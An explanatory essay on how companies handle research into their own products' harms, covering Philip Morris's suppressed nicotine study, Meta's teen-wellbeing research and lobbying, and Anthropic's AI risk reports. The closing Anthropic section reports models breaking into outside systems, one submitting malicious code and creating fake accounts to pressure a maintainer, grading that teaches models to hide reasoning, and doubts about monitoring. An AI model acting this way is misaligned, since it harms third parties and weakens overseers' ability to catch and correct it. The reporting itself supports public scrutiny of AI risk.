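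Hanauer, Bero and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits*, examined how that company's lawyers responded to the threat of lawsuits. Guardino and Daynard, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, found similar conduct across the industry. Lawyers tried to influence what company scientists believed, vetted their research and told them not to publish damaging results. They also exploited attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. A company could send a scientific report through a lawyer, claim that it was legal advice and refuse to hand it over.

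Addiction was an especially sensitive subject because the companies' main defense was that smokers had chosen to smoke. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a Tobacco Institute memo that called a claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

The best account of how this affected a working laboratory comes from Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who joined Philip Morris in 1980. He described his four years there in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which he gave in the federal government's lawsuit against the industry. Philip Morris had hired him to help find a chemical that would act on the brain like nicotine without straining the heart. To test nicotine's appeal reliably, his group let rats press a lever to inject themselves with the drug. The rats kept pressing it until the researchers gave them a second drug that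 blocked nicotine's effects in the brain. A drug that blocked its effects only in the rest of the body didn't stop them.

Managers and company lawyers reviewed the paper, and in January 1983 DeNoble got permission to submit it to *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it. That July his superiors told him to withdraw it. Lawyers had meanwhile spent about six months copying the laboratory's files, and his managers explained that the industry was threatened with lawsuits. When he presented the work at headquarters, a senior executive asked, "Why should I risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever?"

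In November 1983 the company's president, Shep Pollack, visited the laboratory and asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The lawyer then asked whether a government agency would use the same test. When told that it would, the lawyer said, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager ordered him to end the experiments and kill the animals. The stated reason was that the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

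DeNoble was recalling events from about 20 years earlier, and by then he lectured about drug addiction for a living. When the study became public in 1994, Philip Morris denied that the study had found nicotine addictive or that the company had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Some of the findings supported the company's position on the science. DeNoble's rats worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine, and their behavior didn't change when the nicotine was taken away. But the lack of withdrawal effects was the only result his managers encouraged him to publish. Documents also support his account of the secrecy. In a 1986 letter, a company lawyer accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement by presenting a paper at a conference.

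Closing the laboratory also ended the group's work on a possible substitute for nicotine, something Philip Morris had spent years looking for. The group had found one promising chemical, 2'-methylnicotine, which rats seemed to want as much as nicotine. It might have made smoking less dangerous for the heart, but a cigarette containing it would still have produced carcinogenic smoke, so it was not equivalent to DuPont's replacements for CFCs.

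In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public for 50 years. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her finding that they "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents". Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her criticism of the lawyers, who "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". An appeals court unanimously upheld her ruling in 2009.

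### Why Philip Morris changed its position

Philip Morris initially opposed FDA regulation of tobacco. In August 1996 the agency claimed authority over nicotine as a drug and over cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and issued rules to limit marketing to children. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. In 1997 the companies offered to accept limited FDA authority as part of a deal to settle lawsuits against them, but Congress did not approve it. In 1998 they signed a narrower settlement with 46 states, requiring them to pay $206 billion over 25 years. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco.

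Soon after winning, Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted regulation. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) discuss four reasons, based on about 3,000 internal documents, which the company had to release under the 1998 settlement.

In March 2001, Steve Parrish, Philip Morris's head of corporate affairs, told the board of directors that the company should support regulation to gain legitimacy. He presented regulation as part of a plan called Societal Alignment, which was meant to end the company's isolation and make people see it as a normal business. Regulation would make the company look less like an outlaw and more like a drug maker or a brewer.

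Philip Morris publicly said it supported regulation because it wanted predictability. In June 2000 it said the industry would benefit from "knowing what the rules are, and how to follow them". It then tested explanations on 12 focus groups, whose participants found business motives more believable than moral ones, and settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages. The company chose this argument partly because people believed it, but that doesn't make it false. Parrish also told the board that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a Democratic one.

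Litigation gave Philip Morris a more pressing reason to support regulation. The number of cases pending against it peaked in 2000, and between 1995 and 2005 plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 tobacco cases that reached a verdict. A company that had asked for regulation could tell jurors it had reformed, and Philip Morris made this argument in the racketeering case. Regulation could also shift responsibility away from the company. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes a 1998 company paper proposing that the government take on the job of keeping smokers informed about the inherent risks. The warning labels that Congress required in 1965 had already helped tobacco companies argue in court that smokers knew the risks.

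McDaniel and Malone consider public image the most important of the four. In 1997 and 1998, nearly half of Americans viewed Philip Morris unfavorably, which hurt its share price, political influence and employee morale. In a March 2001 company poll, unfavorable opinions fell from 50% to 35% when people were told that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation.

Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001, and many come from people who worked in public relations, so they may exaggerate the importance of image. They are still much better evidence than the company's speeches. None of the four reasons involves research on the dangers of smoking.

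The sequence of events also rules out a new finding as the reason Philip Morris came to support regulation. In October 1999 the company acknowledged on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes disease. But in February 2000, in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness. Within months it was asking for regulation, though it had still not plainly conceded that its product was dangerous. The change since the 1950s was in the company's legal and political position. Lawsuits had once given it a reason to hide research, but by then they had forced it to make its documents public, and it had less left to protect by staying silent.

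### Regulation on the company's terms

Philip Morris said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. Its law firm drafted model legislation, and the company supplied language to members of Congress. In 2001 it favored two Republican bills, one by Representative Tom Davis and a broader one by Senator Bill Frist. Parrish told *The Washington Post* that the company did not back the Davis bill, but its public relations firm appears to have been preparing materials to help Davis promote it.

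The company's lobbyists were blunter about what it would not accept. A 1965 law stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits by smokers. When Frist's staff considered repealing that provision, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them Philip Morris would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

Other tobacco companies opposed both bills. Philip Morris publicly called these companies obstructionists, but one of its lawyers told a member of Congress that their opposition was "actually a good thing" because it would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". The bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stricter bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, which the main health groups also supported. McDaniel and Malone suspect that the company knew this bill would fail. That looks less likely in hindsight,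 because Philip Morris kept supporting the legislation until Congress passed it as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009.

The final law differed a good deal from what the company had asked for in 2001.

| Subject | What Philip Morris sought in 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures, on half of the front and back |
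| Words such as "light" and "mild" | Keep them | Banned them |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Flavor | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | Banned many added flavors, but not menthol |
| Less harmful products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | The FDA must consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking |
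| State laws | Keep the federal limits on states | States may restrict sales and marketing, but may not set product standards |

Philip Morris conceded most on packaging and marketing, and got more of what it wanted on the product itself. The law prohibits the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring a prescription for them, but it did not give the company immunity from lawsuits over harm to smokers.

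### The market leader's advantage

In the years before the law passed, Philip Morris sold about half of cigarettes in the United States. Reynolds American had a little over a quarter of the market and Lorillard about a tenth. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's leading brand.

Most smokers stay with one brand, so a smaller company depends on advertising to win customers from a bigger one. Suppose a market has three companies, the leader has half of it, and 10% of smokers switch every year. If switchers divide evenly among the three companies, the leader loses 5 percentage points and gains 3.3, a net loss of 1.7 points a year. A rule that makes advertising harder and halves the switching would cut that loss to about 0.8 points, and the leader would also spend less on advertising. The rule protects the leader's market share only if small companies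 attract more than their share of switchers. If smokers switched to each company in proportion to its size, the leader's share would stay the same with or without the rule.

The rules on new products favor existing brands more directly. Cigarettes that were on the market by February 15, 2007, don't need FDA approval, but most later products do. A company with a new and possibly safer cigarette therefore has to pay for studies and wait for a decision, while Marlboro stays on sale. Philip Morris could also afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors, which is how a rule usually raises rivals' costs.

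Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris already led it. This is probably right, and the other companies' opposition suggests they expected to lose more than Philip Morris. But the argument is an inference from the law's effects. The documents McDaniel and Malone discuss are about reputation, elections and lawsuits, and include nothing like DuPont's price forecasts for its new chemicals.

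### Two judgments of the law

The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had opposed the 2001 bills, but accepted the later one because they believed Congress would not pass a law over Philip Morris's opposition. They had evidence for this, since health groups had been petitioning the FDA to regulate cigarettes since the late 1970s and the agency still did not. The compromise gave the FDA power over what goes into a cigarette, revived its 1996 rules on marketing to children and let states restrict cigarette advertising again. Smoking was killing an estimated 440,000 Americans a year, so waiting for a better bill also risked lives.

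Critics thought the health groups had been outmaneuvered. *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), from the blog Tobacco Analysis, stated its argument in its title. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* pointed out that the company's planners had considered in 1996 how to divide its opponents, and that the bill was dividing them. Ruth Malone worried instead about how the public would interpret regulation. In the company's own polling, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to think cigarettes can be safe. UCSF (2005), her university, quoted her warning that a bill acceptable to Philip Morris could have "unintended consequences".

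Glantz and colleagues drew on earlier compromises. The 1965 law put warnings on packs, but for more than 40 years it stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. In 1970 health advocates and the companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. This also ended the free antismoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run to balance the advertisements. Those messages had been influencing people more than the advertisements had.

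Their strongest objection is that health groups, which had negotiated the main terms when Republicans controlled Congress, did not reopen them after the 2008 election or after the appeals court upheld the racketeering ruling in May 2009. The groups could probably have removed at least the nonvoting seats that the law gave tobacco companies and growers on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. It is much less clear whether they could also have won a ban on menthol.

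### What has happened since 2009

The large picture warnings were Philip Morris's most visible concession, and the industry has kept them off cigarette packs for more than a decade. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that the FDA proposed nine of them in 2011, and that a federal appeals court struck them down in 2012 after companies argued that they violated free speech. The agency issued 11 new ones in 2020, and litigation was still delaying them in December 2022. Philip Morris stayed out of the first lawsuit, which its competitors brought, but filed its own against the 2020 warnings, even though it had supported the law that required them.

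The ban on "light" and "mild" took effect but may have had little influence on what smokers believe. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* notes that similar bans in other countries had limited effects, partly because companies kept using pack colors that smokers associated with the old names. The FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

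The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2022. It had been falling for decades before the law, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes also contributed, so the FDA deserves credit for at most part of the decline. Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market ten years after the law passed, though its share has slipped since. Critics had predicted this stability, but Philip Morris had also held about half of the market for several years before the law.

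## Meta's research on teenage users

Lawyers and politicians often compare Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, with the tobacco companies, because its researchers found signs that its products harm some teenagers and it kept much of that work private. The comparison is imperfect because scientists agree that smoking causes cancer but still disagree about how much harm social media does. Meta has called for new internet rules since 2019, but it has resisted several child safety bills that would restrict its products.

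### The leaked surveys

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, then called Facebook. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* in Science News Explores, Haugen told senators that the company had "repeatedly misled the public about what its own research reveals".

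Most of the research consisted of surveys and focus groups in which teenagers described how Instagram made them feel. For the survey behind the slide, researchers asked people whether they had experienced any of 12 problems, then asked those who had whether Instagram made the problem better, made it worse or had no effect. Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, released some of the girls' answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021).

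| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Raychoudhury accused the *Journal* of picking the worst results. On 11 of the 12 problems, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt, and "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. The second point is correct, but the misleading wording came from the company's own slide, and the *Journal* had mentioned that the research concerned girls with these problems.

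The samples were also small. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the body image figure came from 150 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to two-fifths. Another widely quoted finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram unprompted for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups of 40 users who were all struggling with their mood, self-esteem or similar problems. The same teenagers said that Instagram's overall effect on them was positive.

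The *Journal* reported that 13% of British teenagers and 6% of American teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that this group was about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 of 2,605 teenagers. Both descriptions are accurate because they use different denominators. But 1% is not reassuring for a product this popular, since among 10 million teenagers it would be 100,000 people.

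More basically, users can't reliably tell how an app affects them. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram doesn't know how she would have felt after an hour of television. In its notes on the slides, Facebook acknowledged that the method was "not fit" to estimate the correlation between Instagram and mental health or to evaluate causal claims. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it also undermines the company's defense, because surveys that can't show Instagram harms girls with poor body image can't show it helps lonely girls either.

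Some outside research supported the company. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies teenagers and technology, told Michigan Public that the large peer-reviewed studies were "mostly null". After the leak, the company released two full sets of slides and voluntarily paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

### Project Mercury

Unlike these surveys, an experiment can test cause, and Meta had begun one before the leak. According to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*, the company started Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected political polarization, news habits, well-being and daily social life. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, Meta reportedly planned to have a random sample of users give up Facebook and Instagram for a month.

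Most of what is publicly known about the results comes from people suing the company. In November 2025, lawyers for school districts described the project in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that after a week without Facebook, participants said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with other people. The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were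 bad".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed. He said it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Such experiments do have this weakness, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook and no placebo is possible. But Meta could have foreseen this before paying for the study, and a company that wanted an answer could have run a longer one or measured sleep, school attendance or visits to a doctor.

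The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They wrote that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew," as quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). These results concern people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, so Meta's answer may have been literally true but still misleading. When the brief came out, the underlying documents were not public and Meta was asking the court to strike them.

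Mercury's result was less of a secret than DuPont's water samples, because the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had published a similar finding in early 2020, after paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Meta staff later helped to produce a much larger experiment. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) describes the resulting working paper, which has 27 authors, eight of them from Meta. The experiment recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election felt better by 0.06 standard deviations than those who gave it up for one week. For Instagram the gain was 0.04, mostly among women under 25.

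These effects are small. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile of emotional well-being to about the 52nd. But a small average effect can include serious harm to a minority. The participants were also adults, so the experiment provides little evidence about 14-year-olds.

### What Meta told the public

Meta usually says publicly that the evidence is mixed. Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* describes it that way, and Rachel Curran, who handles Meta's public policy in Canada, told a parliamentary committee that the research is "really mixed", according to openparliament.ca. Meta's website points out that major depressive episodes among American teenagers fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. None of these statements is false, and by themselves they do not amount to a doubt campaign,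 since they are closer to the state of the science than Mobil's advertisements on climate change were.

State attorneys general make a narrower accusation, that Meta promoted one measure of harmful experiences and suppressed another, as MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025) reports. Meta's public reports estimate what share of the content people view breaks its rules. Its internal surveys asked users whether they had recently had a bad experience. The two can give very different impressions of the same app. Suppose that one view in 2,000 is of something harmful and that a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If exposure is random:

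chance of seeing at least one harmful post = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 63%

A company could truthfully report that 0.05% of views were harmful while most of its teenage users saw something harmful every week.

Meta has continued to study teenagers since the leak. In one internal study, teenagers with a negative view of themselves saw mature, risky or harmful material in 27% of what they viewed, compared with 13.6% for other teenagers, according to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*. Meta cautioned that the first group might have sought it out. Meta's screening tools had caught only a small fraction of the potentially sensitive posts.

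### Which rules Meta wanted

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. The company then ran a long advertising campaign in favor of regulation in general, noting that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulation in 1996. Zuckerberg was more specific in March 2021, when he suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful ones. A smaller competitor might have found this harder than Facebook, which already had large moderation systems, although Zuckerberg said the standard could vary with a platform's size.

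Meta was less receptive to bills about the design of its products. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their features did not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. Snap, X and Microsoft endorsed the bill, but Meta did not, and NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta, campaigned against it. NetChoice also sued to block two California laws, one on design for children and one on addictive feeds, and Meta filed its own suit over the feeds law in November 2025. The companies argue that such laws restrict speech, a serious objection in the United States, and judges have accepted parts of that argument.

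The rule Meta has promoted most actively applies to Apple and Google. In November 2023, Meta asked Congress to require app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloads an app. Utah passed the first such state law in March 2025, and Texas followed, but a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect.

Under Utah's law, the app store has to verify a user's age, link a minor's account to a parent's, get the parent's consent to each download or purchase, and tell the app the user's age group. An app developer that relies on this information in good faith is protected if the information is wrong. Apple and Google therefore have to pay for the checks, store the sensitive data, deal with annoyed customers, and face legal risk if a check fails. Meta has to use the information, but the law doesn't require it to change Instagram's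 feed, notifications or recommendations.

Meta's case for app store age checks is reasonable. A teenager may use dozens of apps, and a parent would rather prove a child's age once than separately for each app. Apple replies that it would have to collect identity data even from people who only want a weather app. Google has accused Meta of trying to offload its own responsibilities. App store checks also don't cover people who open Instagram in a web browser.

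This differs from the strategy of raising rivals' costs, because Meta can gain even if the law has no effect on its social media competitors. It only needs the law to satisfy legislators who might otherwise regulate Instagram directly. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta helps to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, an advocacy group that promotes these laws, which resembles Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. Meta would lose some legal protection, however, because the federal children's privacy law applies to a general-audience service only when the service actually knows that a user is under 13, and an age signal from Apple would make it harder for Meta to claim it didn't know.

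### The 2026 trials

Juries ruled against Meta in two trials over its conduct toward young users that ended in March 2026. In New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its apps, the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed 70%.

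Internal research mattered in the Los Angeles trial because the jury had to decide what the companies knew. The plaintiff's lawyers had to show that Meta should have warned users about a danger, and half of the award was punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. The documents they used included Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers used social media compulsively. Meta had long presented parental controls as an important protection.

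Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, is trivial for a company with annual revenue of about $200 billion. But plaintiffs have filed thousands of similar claims, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost it $8.4 billion.

The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, leaving its arguments for later filings, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube is also appealing, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The appeals could depend on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs tried to avoid it by suing over design features such as endless scrolling.

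The federal judge handling the school districts' and states' cases refused to decide either the first district's claims or the states' claims in Meta's favor without a trial. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the states' case, she noted that neither side had identified the specific statements the states consider deceptive. She declined to rule on those statements and told the states to list them before trial.

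### Does liability punish knowledge?

These lawsuits may discourage the research that makes them possible. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who develop cancer years after exposure to a chemical need scientific studies to prove that it probably caused their illness, and the manufacturer is best placed to do them. If it does none, victims usually can't prove their case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does studies and finds a danger, it has produced evidence against itself. Some courts protect companies that have done state-of-the-art research, but others don't, and plaintiffs typically choose where to sue. Wagner reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

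Steven Shavell had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), summarize his result that a company has the right incentive to learn about risks under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, the incentive depends on the details of the rule. Wagner objects that Shavell assumes victims have other sources of evidence.

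An example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 million of harm. A $20 million redesign would prevent all of that harm. Research would reveal whether the product is dangerous and, for simplicity, is free.

| Can victims prove their case? | Company's expected cost without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
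| Always | $20 million (redesigns to be safe) | $10 million (redesigns only if dangerous) |
| 10% of the time without the company's research, 80% with it | $5 million (does nothing) | $10 million (redesigns only if dangerous) |

Research saves the company $10 million in the first case but costs it $5 million in the second. In the second case, a company that cares only about money won't do the research, and the public faces an expected $50 million of harm that research and redesign could have prevented for $10 million. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to do research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that can buy insurance may prefer not to learn how dangerous its activity is, because finding out could raise its costs.

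Some of Meta's conduct fits Wagner's argument. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. The next month, a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not keep confidential certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers, much as tobacco lawyers once had. Meta called the messages routine legal discussions and said nobody had deleted any findings.

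Meta has also restricted outside researchers. CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023) reports that the company offered academics very little usable data, some of it flawed. In 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements, saying they had violated its privacy rules.

Project Mercury is a weaker example of liability discouraging research. Meta apparently stopped it before families began suing in large numbers in 2022, and the reason quoted in the brief was bad publicity, not legal risk. Around the same time, Meta was preparing the larger election experiment with academics, who had the final say over what they published. Meta also kept surveying thousands of teenagers, which it would not have done if liability simply made ignorance the best policy. It needs to understand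 its users to keep them, and the same work uncovers harm. The threat of lawsuits and leaks probably has less effect on whether Meta does research than on who sees the results, how frankly researchers write and whether anyone follows up.

### Making ignorance costly

Wagner proposes penalizing companies that don't test. If a manufacturer had not done minimum safety research, a victim would need to show only exposure to the product and a serious illness that it might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A company that tested thoroughly, published the results and found little risk would be immune even if later studies proved it wrong. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

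In the example above, suppose the presumption raises victims' chance of winning against an untested product from 10% to 90%. Doing nothing would then cost the company an expected $45 million, so without research it would pay $20 million for the redesign. Research would again save it $10 million.

Wagner acknowledges that, under the proposal, a company that had met the minimum and received a worrying result would have little legal reason to do the expensive follow-up studies, because victims would still be unable to prove their case without them. According to the plaintiffs, Project Mercury stopped at this point. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner goes further and argues that liability rules should force companies to "rigorously investigate" what they have chosen not to know. The article builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court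 can order a company to pay for research into the harm its product may have done.

A duty to test also requires someone to define the test. Chemical regulators have standard laboratory assays, but no equivalent exists for an app that changes every week and affects each user differently. The European Union leaves much of that definition to the companies. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to minors every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too difficult for researchers to get that data. If outside researchers could run the experiments, a company would gain much less by stopping its own.

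## Anthropic: published risk findings and support for AI laws

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published a lot of unflattering research about its own products and has backed specific laws to regulate them. Meta has done much less of either. But in October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker in important ways than one already introduced there.

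Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues that a careful company at the front of the field can get the others to follow its example. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. Anthropic therefore has a safety argument for trying to lead the field, as any ambitious competitor would, which makes its motives hard to judge.

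### What Anthropic has published

Much of Anthropic's risk research concerns misalignment, roughly the possibility that a model will act in harmful ways its developers never intended. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

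In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The new assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages. It considers misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behavior almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each of these, the expected harm is the product of three terms:

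expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The last term depends heavily on how well Anthropic monitors its models. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm instead of 50%, the expected harm falls by four-fifths. Anthropic mostly describes the terms in words such as "somewhat unlikely", because nobody can measure them well. Its argument starts from the claim that current models are bad at doing complicated things in secret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

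Some of the incidents behind the higher rating happened during Anthropic's own security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

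In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs.

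In a letter to Congress, Anthropic gave a more reassuring account of its models' break-ins, writing that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, included the letter in a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled it better. The letter is the clearest case of Anthropic playing down its own findings, though the company had disclosed the incidents itself.

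In the August report, Anthropic also admitted mistakes that it did not have to reveal. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. It had also let its grading process put pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Mowshowitz was impressed that Anthropic disclosed so much, but was less persuaded by its assurance that monitoring would catch a dangerous model. The company had not noticed the earlier break-ins until problems at OpenAI prompted it to look.

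Other findings concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that models might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The August report revealed an unreleased system called Model 2, which staff were using heavily to write software and generate training data. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic expects serious risks to begin when AI doubles the pace of progress. It said this had not yet happened, but that it was less confident of this than before.

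### What Anthropic has withheld

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

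The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If the low risk rating depends mainly on what models cannot yet do, it will not last long when capabilities are improving quickly.

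Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR had much more access in its next project, but the public record was less complete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

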